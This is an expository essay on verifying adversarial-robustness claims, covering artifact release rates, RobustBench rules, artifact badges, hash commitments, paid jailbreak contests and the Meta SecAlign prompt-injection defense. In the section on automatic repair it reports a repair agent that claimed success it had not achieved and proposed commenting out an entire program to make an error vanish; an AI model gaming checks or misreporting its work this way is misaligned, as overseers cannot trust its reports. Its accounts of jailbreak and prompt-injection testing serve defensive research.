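The 44% and 46% figures for the Olszewski study refer to the same result. Heye and colleagues give 46%, while *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) gives 44% and calculates that about 18% of all the papers studied had available, working code. The difference of about six artifacts doesn't matter here.

According to Heye and colleagues, only 20% of the code repositories that Olszewski's team tested produced the published results. The other papers may still be right, because a missing dataset or an unstated setting can change the numbers.

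*Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) describes an attempt by Hwang and colleagues to reproduce Tree-Ring, a method that hides a watermark in generated images. They closely matched its published detection score on unattacked images, but not its robustness to rotation. On rotated images they measured 0.463, while the original paper had reported 0.935, on a scale where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing. They traced the gap to the fact that rotating the finished picture does not rotate the model's internal representation of it in the same way, and they found the same effect with other model versions and settings.

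Many security conferences now have artifact evaluation committees, whose volunteers test the code that authors submit. *Forging Tree-Ring* reports that Olszewski and colleagues found no statistically significant change in artifact availability after conferences introduced these committees. However, artifacts that had passed evaluation worked more often than the others. The committees may have improved them, or careful authors may have been more likely to apply for evaluation.

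Rani and Rossow more recently reported higher figures, but they counted something else. They started with 2,268 records from ReproDB, a database of research artifacts, for papers from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 352 had no usable link, another 24 failed to download, and 504 of the rest contained no suitable code, which left 1,388.

If the database favors papers with artifacts, 61% is too high as a release rate for the conferences. It could also be too low, because 327 of the 504 exclusions were web pages, and a project page may link to code that the automatic download missed. Rani and Rossow scanned the 1,388 artifacts for security problems without running them, so the study has no run rate to compare with the 46%.

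About 84% of the records had a usable link, but Rani and Rossow could download code for 61%. Counting links in papers will probably overstate how often code was released.

### Why released code stops running

The most common obstacles for Carlini and colleagues were outdated software libraries and missing instructions for training a new model or installing the required packages. One example of outdated software was code for version 0.11 of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The missing training instructions suggest that some repositories also lacked usable weights, since someone who has the trained weights doesn't need to train a model.

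Old libraries make released code hard to run. A defense written for an early version of TensorFlow calls functions that later versions have renamed or removed, so the checker installs the early version. That release needs an old version of Python and perhaps an old graphics driver, which may not work with a new card. The checker then has to find an old machine, run the model slowly without a graphics card, or rewrite the defense for a current library and risk changing its behavior.

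Of the 51 implementations that Carlini and colleagues got to run, 16 use TensorFlow 1, so someone who repeats the exercise in a few years will probably get fewer of them to work.

Recent code also fails to run. Chen tried 18 artifacts from papers published between 2023 and 2026, and ten ran unchanged. Repairs that changed only the software environment got one more to run. Five artifacts had no list of required packages in the expected place, two had lists that the standard Python installer could not read, and four depended on outside services or datasets (some had more than one problem). The attempted repairs took only 7 to 132 seconds, but installing packages can't restore a dataset or an online service.

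Packaging software in a container, an isolated environment with its own copy of the operating system and libraries, doesn't fully prevent the software from breaking over time. Authors usually publish a recipe that the checker's computer follows to build the container, downloading packages as it goes. Chen tested a benchmark of 102 software vulnerabilities, each with such a recipe, and several builds failed because the recipe pointed to package servers for operating-system versions that were no longer supported. Chen got three of the tests working by changing one to three lines in each, either to point the recipe to an archive of old packages or to adjust the build script. Authors could avoid the problem by publishing the finished container along with the recipe, though the file would be larger.

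Files can also disappear. Two artifacts in Chen's audit were on a site for anonymous peer review, where links expire. Both were reachable when Chen first checked but gone when Chen tried to download them. This seems uncommon for recent papers in general, since only 24 of Rani and Rossow's 1,916 download attempts failed. But two of the 24 were for records that Zenodo, a research archive, listed as permanently unavailable.

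Running old code can also put the checker at risk. Rani and Rossow's scanners flagged 611 of the 1,388 artifacts for loading data in a way that could let a malicious file run its own commands, a weakness of some common checkpoint formats. The scanners also found packages with known vulnerabilities in 605 artifacts. A scanner's warning doesn't prove that a flaw is exploitable, and when Rani and Rossow reviewed a sample of 250 findings, fewer than half were relevant to security. Checkers need the original package versions to reproduce a result, but security flaws in those versions become public over time, so the practical solution is to run the code on an isolated machine with no private data.

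### Automatic repair

Much of this repair work is reading an error message, installing something and trying again, which a language-model agent can do. Heye and colleagues tested this on the 311 artifacts mentioned above, using an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and inexpensive model. The agent received the paper, the code and any README file, then entered commands in a fresh container and read the output until the program ran or it had no more fixes to try.

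The agent set up 23 (28%) of the 82 artifacts that people had run from the README alone. It often failed because a program needed special hardware or a graphical desktop that the container lacked. In one test it opened a text editor it could not operate and did not try to change the file another way. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, which was far behind the best models by 2026, so the 28% is weak evidence of what current agents can do. Heye and colleagues suggest repeating the test with stronger models.

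The agent also reported success on 46 artifacts that people had not managed to run from the README. Heye and colleagues count these as errors. Some may have been real repairs that went beyond the instructions, but an agent can also get rid of an error by disabling code. During development, their agent proposed turning an entire program into comments, which a computer skips, so the program would have finished without an error but computed nothing.

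When an agent has repaired a defense's code, checking ordinary accuracy will expose a program that computes nothing, but it may miss one that has lost part of the defense. The checker should therefore also read the agent's changes to the code. Otherwise, an attack on the repaired model might succeed only because the agent disabled the defense.

A program's own report of success is also weak evidence. Chen took 30 vulnerability tests that had reported success and ran them on software in which the developers had fixed the vulnerability. Twenty still reported success, so their original reports did not show that they had reproduced the intended vulnerability.

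### Weights and language-model defenses

None of the results in the table counts checkpoints separately from code. Rani and Rossow found one artifact with model weights and no code, but don't say how many of the 1,388 artifacts with code also included weights. Croce and Hein counted 42 public models out of 49, but included only models they could obtain or retrain. The release rate for weights could therefore be well below the rate for code, and it can't safely be inferred from either study.

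The table also has no row for defenses against jailbreaks or against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of the security of AI agents and analyzed 22 experimental ones with public artifacts, but 22 of 66 is not a release rate for defenses. The 22 are studies of attacks, and Baek and colleagues included a study among them only if it had public artifacts. They state that their findings do not estimate how often researchers in the field release artifacts.

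Chen's 57% is closer to a real rate for recent work with language models, because papers didn't need an artifact to be included in the sample of 104. But those papers are about finding and testing software vulnerabilities, and researchers in that area may have different reasons for sharing or withholding code than those who develop jailbreak defenses.

### Why a defense without files can look unbroken

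When a paper releases neither code nor weights, its defense may remain unbroken only because nobody has tried to attack it. Release rates therefore affect how to interpret the record of broken defenses.

Suppose 50 defenses are published with code and weights and 50 without. In each group, 10 defenses are robust and 40 are weak. Other researchers attack a random 60% of the first group and a random 10% of the second, and they break every weak defense they attack. On average, they break 24 defenses with code and weights and 4 without. Someone who reads only the attack papers would see six times as many failures in the first group, although the two groups are equally robust.

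The same assumptions show how much an unbroken record is worth. If a share *r* of the defenses is robust and researchers attack a share *a* of them, then

$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{unbroken})=\frac{r}{r+(1-r)(1-a)}$$

In the example, *r* is 0.2. For defenses with files, *a* is 0.6, and an unbroken defense has a 38% chance of being robust. For defenses without files, *a* is 0.1, and the chance is 22%, barely above the 20% chance before any attacks.

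Attackers don't choose defenses at random. They may prefer famous defenses or ones that look weak, and authors who doubt their results may be slower to release their code and weights. Most released defenses have probably never faced a serious outside attack. Carlini and colleagues count over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective, compared with 211 distinct defenses for which they found code.

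Athalye and colleagues avoided this selection effect in their 2018 study by examining all nine defenses that met their rule. If they had attacked only the defenses with complete public code, they would have missed four of their seven breaks.

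## What leaderboards and conferences require

Most released defenses never undergo a serious outside attack, but leaderboard maintainers can run at least one. The maintainers of RobustBench run AutoAttack on image classifiers that authors submit, then publish the results. Conferences mostly ask authors to release their files, and at some conferences volunteers check whether the files reproduce the paper's numbers.

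### How authors enter a model in RobustBench

Each RobustBench category uses one threat model. The main CIFAR-10 category allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and another allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5. The ImageNet limit is 4/255. If a paper claims robustness at a different limit, the leaderboard's result doesn't test exactly that claim. In 2020 RobustBench's website, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, noted that six of the CIFAR-10 entries used a limit of 0.031, or about 7.9/255, which is so close to 8/255 that the difference hardly matters.

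Croce and colleagues (2021) set three conditions for a new leaderboard entry. The model must satisfy technical restrictions that rule out several kinds of defense. A public paper, which can be a preprint, must describe the method. Entrants must also share the checkpoint, though "not necessarily publicly".

Under the instructions that Croce and colleagues published with version 1.1.1 of their software in April 2025, an author submitting a CIFAR-10 model runs a supplied function on all 10,000 test images. The function measures ordinary accuracy, runs AutoAttack and can save both results in a file. The author adds other details by hand, including the robust accuracy that the paper reported, and opens a public request on GitHub. The example file, for a model by Rice, Wong and Kolter, lists both the paper's robust accuracy of 58% and the leaderboard's figure of 53.42% under AutoAttack.

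According to the 2021 paper, the maintainers evaluate each submitted model themselves rather than relying on the author's run. On a single V100 graphics processor, this took 11.8 hours for a CIFAR-10 network called WRN-28-10 and 1.6 hours for a small ImageNet network. When they evaluated four models with four random seeds each, the standard deviation was never more than 0.018 percentage points, so the attack's random choices have almost no effect on the result.

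The automatic tests described in the software's instructions measure only accuracy on unperturbed inputs. They would catch a model that loads incorrectly but could miss a checkpoint trained with the wrong weight decay, so the maintainers' AutoAttack run is the more important check.

The 2021 rules also allowed temporary entries without a checkpoint. Submitters had to run AutoAttack themselves, and the leaderboard marked the result "unverified". The maintainers could later remove the entry if the submitters didn't provide the checkpoint. The April 2025 instructions describe only public and private submission and don't mention unverified entries.

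Anyone who finds a stronger attack on a model in the leaderboard can report it through another GitHub form. A separate column lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each model, including by the authors' own attacks. In 2020, RobustBench displayed the paper's figure instead of AutoAttack's for five of the main CIFAR-10 entries, because the authors' attacks had found slightly lower robust accuracy. An author's figure replaces AutoAttack's only when it is lower. This rule is sound because a successful attack lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy no matter who runs it.

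Models that score badly stay on the leaderboard. The 2020 version included four defended models with robust accuracy below 2%, two of them from papers at major conferences, ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020. Someone who read only the papers would not have known how weak these defenses were.

Small differences in rank mean little, however. In the April 2025 collection, the top two ImageNet models have 59.68% and 59.56% robust accuracy. RobustBench tests ImageNet models on 5,000 photographs, so the two differ by six photographs. Croce and colleagues found that changing the PyTorch version could shift a model's ordinary accuracy by up to 0.16 points, or eight photographs, so they kept the software versions fixed.

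### What private submission leaves untested

To keep a checkpoint private, authors open the same GitHub request, mark it as private and email the file to the maintainers. The maintainers add the model to the leaderboard but leave it out of the public collection and do not share the checkpoint.

The leaderboard's evaluation is much better than the authors' own because outsiders with no stake in the result run white-box attacks on the actual model. But the model gets only one standard test, and the form for reporting stronger attacks is nearly useless to someone who doesn't have the weights. That leaves adaptive white-box attacks to the maintainers, who promised in 2021 to run them when AutoAttack gave a warning.

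Suppose a public model and a private model both score 60% under AutoAttack. Over the next two years, three teams attack the public model and lower its score to 57%. Outsiders can't attack the private model in the same way, so it stays at 60% and looks more robust, though the difference may come entirely from how much each model was tested.

Private submission also makes it harder to detect defenses that work only against AutoAttack. Authors can run AutoAttack as often as they like before submitting and keep adjusting the defense until it scores well. Croce and colleagues worry about this and invite adaptive attacks partly to counter it. For a private entry, readers depend on the maintainers having had time to run those attacks.

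NIST, the US standards agency, runs a leaderboard for programs that look for backdoors (hidden malicious behavior) in trained models. Entrants send NIST their program in a container, and NIST's software runs it on models withheld from entrants and posts the score. Entrants therefore cannot tune their work to the test as easily as they can on RobustBench, whose images and attacks are public so that anyone can repeat its evaluations.

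A secret attack would help against this kind of tuning, but authors who received a bad score could not check whether the attack had stayed within the threat model. The maintainers could make that check possible by publishing the altered images afterward, while keeping the attack program secret. Other researchers would still need the model to confirm that it mislabels them.

### The defenses that RobustBench excludes

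RobustBench accepts only models that generally have nonzero gradients. Without a usable gradient, an attacker must either use a weaker method or find a replacement gradient that suits the particular defense. Croce and colleagues argue that this search is hard to turn into a standard test. They cite thermometer encoding as a defense the rule excludes.

Models must also give the same output every time they receive the same image. Randomness weakens standard attacks by making gradient estimates noisy, and robust accuracy needs a different definition for a model whose outputs vary. This rule excludes the defenses ME-Net (2019), stochastic activation pruning, and Xie and colleagues' random image resizing.

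A third restriction excludes models that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image, as Defense-GAN does. Calculating a gradient through that optimization is difficult or takes a great deal of computation. Attackers usually need a loss function designed by hand for the defense.

There is good evidence that these kinds of defenses need more testing than AutoAttack provides. Athalye and colleagues partly or fully defeated four of the defenses just named, and Croce and Hein's 2020 survey found large overstatements of robustness much more often among randomized models than among the others.

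But RobustBench's restrictions exclude many of the claims that most need an outside check. A randomized defense can't get a RobustBench score, and readers can't tell from a missing entry whether a defense was ineligible or never submitted. SABRE, which rounds pixel values, would probably have been ineligible too. A public list of excluded defenses, with the reason for each, would help readers without requiring any new attacks.

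Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions could discourage some lines of research. They considered a reliable result more important than accepting every defense, and said in 2021 that they would relax the restrictions once reliable standard tests existed. All three restrictions were still in the April 2025 instructions. According to those instructions, a randomized defense can be truly robust if it comes with a proof, which is an exception to the reasoning behind the restrictions. Certified models are also welcome, although the leaderboard mainly measures robustness by attacking models.

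Meeting the restrictions doesn't guarantee an accurate result either, since the k-Winners-Take-All model met all three and AutoAttack still overstated its robustness.

### How many models are public

In 2021, the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard had 63 entries, and RobustBench's public collection included 39 of those models (62%). The table compares the 2021 counts with the collection in April 2025. The 2025 figures exclude undefended networks.

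| Category | On the leaderboard, 2021 | Public collection, 2021 | Public collection, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 63 | 39 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length up to 0.5 | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 14 | 14 | 38 |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 per pixel value | 6 | 5 | 29 |

The 62% is probably lower than the share of listed models with public weights, because some of the 24 CIFAR-10 models missing from the 2021 collection may have been available from their authors' own pages. The maintainers needed each author's permission to include a model, and at the time they accepted only PyTorch models. They also wanted the collection to contain the most robust models, so they had little reason to add one with almost no robustness.

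It also can't serve as a release rate for defense papers in general, because authors who expect a poor result can choose not to submit, and the excluded kinds of defense don't appear.

According to the April 2025 instructions, the leaderboard has slightly more models than the public collection, either because nobody has added the missing ones yet or because their authors object. If this is true for CIFAR-10, the share of models that are public has risen a good deal since 2021. The instructions don't include the leaderboard's total size.

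Croce and colleagues last changed the code on March 31, 2025, and released version 1.1.1 on April 11, according to records from that August and September. The repository then had six open issues. Authors submit models by opening an issue, so the queue was short, though that may only mean that few people were submitting. The newest CIFAR-10 models in the collection come from 2024 papers. Anyone relying on the leaderboard in late 2026 should check the date of its newest entries before assuming that the top model is still the best.

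RobustBench costs very little to run. In 2021 its public models took up about 24 gigabytes, which fit into a storage plan costing two dollars a month, and the evaluations ran on computers the maintainers' research groups already owned. The scarce resource is the maintainers' time, especially for adaptive attacks.

### Leaderboards with different rules

RobustML, an older website, depends on volunteers for adaptive attacks. It lists published white-box defenses with open-source code. Each entry gives the threat model, the accuracy the paper claims, and any analyses by other people, who must also publish their code. RobustML's accompanying software defines a common format for defenses and attacks, so one function can run any attack written for a particular defense against that defense.

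RobustML can test claims that RobustBench can't. It includes thermometer encoding, stochastic activation pruning and Xie's defense, all of which break RobustBench's restrictions. It also keeps each paper's threat model. The entry for stochastic activation pruning, for example, lists a claim of 51% accuracy when each pixel value changes by at most 4/255. An attack at RobustBench's limit of 8/255 would not refute that claim, even if it reduced accuracy to zero.

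The weakness of this approach is that a listed defense may never be attacked. RobustML has 17 entries from 14 papers, the most recent from NeurIPS 2019. Croce and colleagues explain that the site doesn't run attacks itself and that volunteers did not submit evaluations often enough. The shortage of evaluations is not surprising, since researchers get little professional credit for breaking a single defense.

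In other early attempts, outsiders tested the defenses but chose poor tests. DEEPSEC ran many attacks against many defenses, and Carlini criticized it for reporting the average result across attacks instead of the worst. Another leaderboard used RayS, a strong black-box attack that needs only the model's predicted labels. It often overestimated robust accuracy, giving higher figures than the papers' own evaluations. Competitions at NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018 had fixed deadlines, so they could compare only the defenses available at the time.

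A leaderboard's team can also train all the models itself. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) did this for models that classify rows of data, such as credit applications. It combined five network designs with several training methods and released the resulting models. After standard training on a dataset of web addresses, the five designs had ordinary accuracies between 92.5% and 94.4%, but their robust accuracies ranged from 8.9% to 58.0%.

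Having one team train every model and choose the settings makes the comparison between methods fairer. But the results don't test the claims in the original papers. If a method does badly, its inventors can reply that their own model had better settings. Simonetto and colleagues also accept models from other teams, and those models' results would be easier to connect to a paper.

| Leaderboard and type of entry | What the authors of a defense provide | Who runs the attacks | Whether outsiders can attack the model |
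|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench, public | Paper, checkpoint and model code | The maintainers; others can report stronger attacks | Yes |
| RobustBench, private | Paper, and a checkpoint by email | The maintainers | Not with the weights |
| RobustBench, unverified (2021 rules) | Paper and their own AutoAttack result | The authors | Only if they release the model elsewhere |
| RobustML | Published paper and open-source code | Volunteers | Yes, if the release includes a working model |
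| Tabular Bench, original models | Nothing | Simonetto and colleagues | Yes |

Croce and colleagues expect RobustBench's structure to work for other kinds of data, including text. For language models, though, its maintainers would have to settle some questions that don't come up with images. Changes to a prompt usually have no limit like the 8/255 bound on pixel changes, and a harmful answer is harder to recognize than a wrong label.

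A leaderboard for jailbreak defenses would have to fix the list of harmful requests, the number of attempts for each request and the exact version of the judge, because changing any of these could change the ranking. The maintainers should also record how often each defended model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise rank first. Publishing the successful prompts and the model's answers would at least let readers check the judge's decisions.

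### What conferences ask for

Conferences have more influence over authors than leaderboards do, because researchers need publications more than a rank. At many leading computer science conferences, committees now test the artifacts that authors submit. According to Rani and Rossow, this began on a voluntary basis in 2011 at ESEC/FSE, a software-engineering conference. Most of the conferences they discuss encourage release by awarding badges, but USENIX Security, one of the four leading computer security conferences, requires authors to release their artifacts.

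A requirement is more useful for robustness claims than a voluntary badge, because authors who doubt their own results are the least likely to volunteer. The requirement also needs to specify what authors must release. Rani and Rossow describe artifact evaluation as a way to encourage sharing source code, datasets and experimental pipelines, but they don't list trained weights. If a conference asks only for "artifacts", researchers can publish the code for a defense and withhold the checkpoint. Anyone checking the claim would then have to retrain the model and argue about the training settings.

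RobustBench has nearly the opposite rule. Its maintainers insist on seeing the checkpoint but let the authors keep it from everyone else.

It is harder to show that conference rules increase the number of releases. Of the 1,388 artifacts with code that Rani and Rossow collected for 2023 to 2025, 510 came from USENIX Security, 418 from ACM CCS, 279 from IEEE S&P and 181 from NDSS. These totals aren't adjusted for conference size, and a conference that publishes more papers will have more artifacts even if its rules make no difference. The yearly totals don't show a steady increase either, with 399 for 2023, 506 for 2024 and 483 for 2025.

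A better test would compare availability at one conference before and after it introduced a rule, then compare that change with the change at a similar conference that had no such rule. Olszewski and colleagues found no significant change in availability after artifact committees began, but those committees ran voluntary evaluations, and a requirement could have a larger effect.

Authors use checklists to report details of their experiments, which can produce useful information with very little effort. Croce and colleagues used a reproducibility checklist for their 2021 paper, and it led them to measure how much AutoAttack's results varied and how long the attack took to run. For a defense paper, such measurements have limited value as evidence, because an attack with a bug can fail in the same way on every run, giving a very small standard deviation and a completely wrong robust accuracy.

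### What an artifact badge certifies

Conferences use different names and rules for their badges. In the set that Rani and Rossow describe, "available" means that other people can get the files, "functional" means that the program works, and "reproduced" means that the committee ran it and got the paper's results. A defense can deserve all of these badges even if it isn't robust.

Suppose a paper claims 83% robust accuracy for a model with 85% ordinary accuracy, and the threat model allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The authors' attack starts from the original image and takes 40 steps. Each step should change a pixel value by 2/255, but a programmer has divided by 255 twice. The total change to any pixel value is then at most

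$$40\times\frac{2}{255^2}\approx 0.0012\approx\frac{0.31}{255}$$

The attack uses less than 4% of the change that the threat model allows. Its failure says almost nothing about the claim.

An artifact committee can correctly award badges to a paper whose robustness claim is false. Suppose the committee downloads the files, installs the software and runs the evaluation script, which prints 83% robust accuracy. The paper has earned the badges because the files are available, the program runs and the number matches the one in the paper. But if the script's attack uses the wrong step size, correcting it might show that robust accuracy is zero.

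Measuring the largest change in the altered images would expose this bug at once. But a committee that has promised only to reproduce the paper's result has no reason to check this, and its members may know little about adversarial examples.

Rani and Rossow raise a similar concern about software security. They argue that people may trust an artifact because of the conference's reputation, even though the committee never checked whether the program was safe to run. Readers could likewise misinterpret a "reproduced" badge on a defense paper, because the word sounds like confirmation of the paper's claim.

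Badges still help with robustness claims. A committee that makes authors fix missing packages and broken links saves work for anyone who wants to attack the model. If the committee reproduces the results, the attacker also knows that the files match the paper, which prevents many later disputes. A working release may be the only way for outsiders to test defenses that RobustBench excludes, such as randomized ones.

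Conferences could get more from the same process by requiring defense authors to include in their evaluation code an AutoAttack run, a test with much larger changes than the threat model allows, and a measurement of the largest change in the altered images. The committee would reproduce those results along with everything else. The AutoAttack run could finish overnight on one graphics processor for a CIFAR-10 network like the one that took RobustBench's maintainers 11.8 hours, and it would take less time for a defense that fails badly.

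This would not replace adaptive attacks, and randomized defenses would need a different standard test. Committee members could object that they already have too many artifacts to run. They could limit the extra tests to papers that claim robustness and use a random sample of 1,000 images. For CIFAR-10, the sample would cut the computation by about nine-tenths and still show that a claim of 83% robustness is false when the model has none.

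## How to check claims about models that cannot be published

An artifact committee can test only the files that authors can share. Companies that sell access to a language model usually keep its weights on their own servers, and they have better reasons to do so than most academics who withhold a checkpoint.

A company's model weights are its main asset. They cost a great deal to produce and almost nothing to copy, so a competitor who downloaded them could sell the same service without paying for the research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't share everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors.

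The danger of misuse is a stronger reason not to publish weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, and the filters on the company's servers aren't part of the release. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, can find unknown security flaws when given the right tools and access, and can develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If OpenAI published the weights so that researchers could check how reliably the model refuses to hack, criminals could train it to stop refusing, and OpenAI could not undo the release.

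Some owners have no right to publish their models. A hospital may have trained a classifier on patient records, and an attacker might recover parts of those records from the weights. A company may have built its model on data or a base model whose license forbids redistribution.

### Which claims the objection covers

Most of the image defenses discussed so far raise none of these problems. A CIFAR-10 classifier, which labels pictures of things like frogs and trucks, is useless to a criminal, and the strongest ones are already public. The objection applies mainly to claims about one particular commercial model. It has little force against claims about a method, because researchers can often demonstrate a method on a smaller open model.

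Even if a model's weights were published, they might not be enough to check a claim about its robustness. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as several layers: refusals the model learned in training, separate classifiers that monitor the system, and later detection of abusive users. The robustness claim covers all the layers together, but the weights contain only the learned refusals.

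Claims about models that cannot be published usually assume a weaker attacker. Customers of a hosted model can't see its weights, so the owner only needs to claim robustness against people who send queries. A checker with the weights could still find failures sooner, but a white-box attack would not by itself refute a black-box claim.

Model owners can make their claims more precise without publishing anything secret. For example, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than earlier models. To test a claim like that, an outsider needs the details that a jailbreak leaderboard would have to standardize, starting with the list of harmful requests.

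### Querying the hosted model

A checker who can query the model has the same access as a customer who misuses it, so a successful attack directly refutes the robustness claim.

The number of attempts matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a prompt gets past the defense with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

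$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a prompt works 1% of the time, the chance that it works at least once is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. An owner can therefore truthfully report a 99% refusal rate for a system that almost always fails against an attacker who keeps trying.

Mosbach and colleagues' experiments showed that failed queries are weaker evidence than failed white-box attacks. The owner may also block the checker's account, since abuse detection flags people who repeatedly send harmful requests. A block after 50 attempts shows that the owner can stop one person with one account, but an attacker may have hundreds of accounts. Checkers therefore need the owner's permission to continue, which makes the test less independent.

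### When the owner changes the model

A company can replace the weights, retrain a filter or rewrite the system prompt without changing the product's name. Researchers can then no longer repeat earlier results.

Suppose a checker reports in March that 30 of 100 attack prompts succeed against a hosted model. Another checker tries the same prompts in May, and only two succeed. The first checker may have made a mistake, the owner may have made the whole system more robust, or the owner may have blocked those 30 prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. Outsiders can't tell which, because they have no copy of the March version. SABRE's code also changed after an attack, but researchers could compare the versions.

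Even openly announced updates quickly make results out of date. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that the two companies published tests of each other's models in August 2025. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well on jailbreak tests aimed at their trained-in safeguards. Both companies had relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, so the result doesn't measure the protection of the full product. By the time they published, both had newer models that they said had improved, but the original tests can't confirm that improvement.

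Results from testing before release may not apply to the released model, because the developer may keep training it afterward. According to OpenAI's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. The final candidates are much more useful for checking a claim about the released product, although the filters around the model can still change.

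Owners could keep dated versions of a model available for a year or so, and state whether each version's filters and instructions also stay fixed. Checkers should save every prompt and answer with the date. They can also send the same harmless questions every day and look for a sudden change in the answers. This would reveal many changes to the model, but probably not a new filter that acts only on dangerous requests.

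### Committing to one version with a hash

An owner can prove later which version it had at the time of a test, without publishing it. The owner puts the weights, filters, instructions and settings in a package, *w*, and adds a long random number, *r*. It then publishes

$$D=H(r\,\|\,w)$$

where *H* is a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, and the double bar means that *w* follows *r* in one file. The result, *D*, is only 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the package. The random number matters most when the owner commits to something short, such as the instructions alone, because outsiders could otherwise guess the text and test each guess against the hash.

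In a dispute, the owner shows *r* and *w* to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. A match means the owner hasn't altered the package, since nobody knows a practical way to find a different package with the same SHA-256 hash.

The hash doesn't prove that the server ran this package. An owner could commit to a cautious model and serve customers a different one. An auditor inside the company could compute the hash from the running system, or rerun the checker's saved prompts on the committed package and compare the answers. Exact matches require the same random seeds and nearly identical hardware and software, so the owner has to record these. The owner also has to keep the package, because it can't be recovered from the hash.

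A commitment only lets two people confirm that they tested the same system. They need other evidence to determine whether the system was robust.

### Paying people to attack

In a public attack contest, the model's owner offers money for a successful attack. Contestants normally receive query access, a list of forbidden requests and permission to try them. If nobody succeeds, the owner can claim that a specific number of people tried to achieve a defined goal and failed, and can state the reward and the time they had.

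Anthropic used such contests to test filters it calls constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one filter that screens the user's messages and another that screens the answer as the model writes it. Both learn from examples that a language model generates from written rules about allowed and forbidden content.

In the first contest, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a second version. On real customer traffic, this version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

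In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to make a version of the system answer eight forbidden questions. According to the company, 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. Four got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The result of the first contest therefore did not hold for the second system. The two contests involved similar amounts of work but different systems, questions and contestants, so it is hard to say what made the difference.

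The result can also depend on the definition of success. The paper includes instructions for a language model that judges the answers. An answer counts as a material success only if it covers a minimum number of listed topics. Raising that minimum makes the defense look better without changing the defense, so the owner should set it before the contest. If the topics are too dangerous to publish, the owner should publish the minimum afterward.

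The size of the reward affects who takes part and how long they try. In the first contest, participants spent an average of about 16 hours each. Suppose an expert expects to need 40 hours for a 5% chance of winning $15,000. The expected reward is $750, or less than $19 an hour, and most experts have better-paid work. A real attacker may have much more to gain. When a contest has no winner, readers should consider the reward and the contestants' experience as well as the total hours.

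Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) describe a later, more efficient version in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They credit HackerOne, which organizes paid security testing, with supporting their attack program, and thank the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and the nonprofit FAR.AI for attacking "various versions" of the system. Using several teams is better than relying on one contest, but a failed attack on an early version doesn't test the final one, so the owner should say which team tested which version.

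### Putting the same defense on an open model

An owner who can't publish a commercial model may be able to publish another model with the same defense. Checkers can then use its weights to try any white-box attack. These attacks test whether the defense can work, though the commercial model may behave differently.

Meta SecAlign is an open language model trained to resist prompt injection. Its developers released it so that other researchers could study and attack the defense. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) also applies the training method to three other open models, which lets readers see how well results on one model predict results on another. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after this training.

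| Test | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.6-27B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 100% → 1.0% | 100% → 0% | 87.0% → 3.4% |
| SEP | 97.3% → 5.8% | 98.9% → 6.4% | 96.2% → 5.4% |
| TaskTracker | 13.9% → 0.2% | 30.8% → 0.1% | 33.4% → 0.1% |
| InjecAgent | 3.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 2.3% | 1.0% → 0% |
| AgentDojo | 3.4% → 0.7% | 26.7% → 2.2% | 4.9% → 1.2% |

The training lowered attack success for every model on every test, which is good evidence that the method's effect on these attacks isn't limited to one model. It also did little harm to ordinary performance. On AgentDojo, where models complete tasks with software tools, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by one to two percentage points.

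The exact figures don't carry over as well. With the defense, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0.7% of the time against the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.2% of the time against the 27-billion-parameter one, about three times as often. The smaller model probably looked safer partly because it was less capable. Without the defense, it completed 43.3% of the ordinary AgentDojo tasks, compared with 89.7% for the larger model, so it may often have tried to follow an attacker's instruction and failed. A small stand-in can therefore make a defense look stronger than it would be on a capable commercial model.

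The Meta SecAlign paper calls its standard tests static attacks, and a low success rate for fixed attacks is only a starting point for judging robustness. Nasr and colleagues later tested 12 defenses, including Meta SecAlign, and it too failed against attacks they adapted to it. This supports the release, because researchers with the weights could find out how far the reported figures held.

An owner who uses a stand-in for a commercial model should train it with the same program, rules and data, and explain any differences. Otherwise the owner can dismiss every successful attack as a problem with the stand-in while still citing failed attacks as evidence that the commercial model is robust.

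### Giving outside evaluators more access

A model's owner can give evaluators much more access than customers get without publishing the model. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the reasoning the model writes before its final answer. As with a private submission to RobustBench, this lets outsiders test the actual model, but other researchers can't repeat the test.

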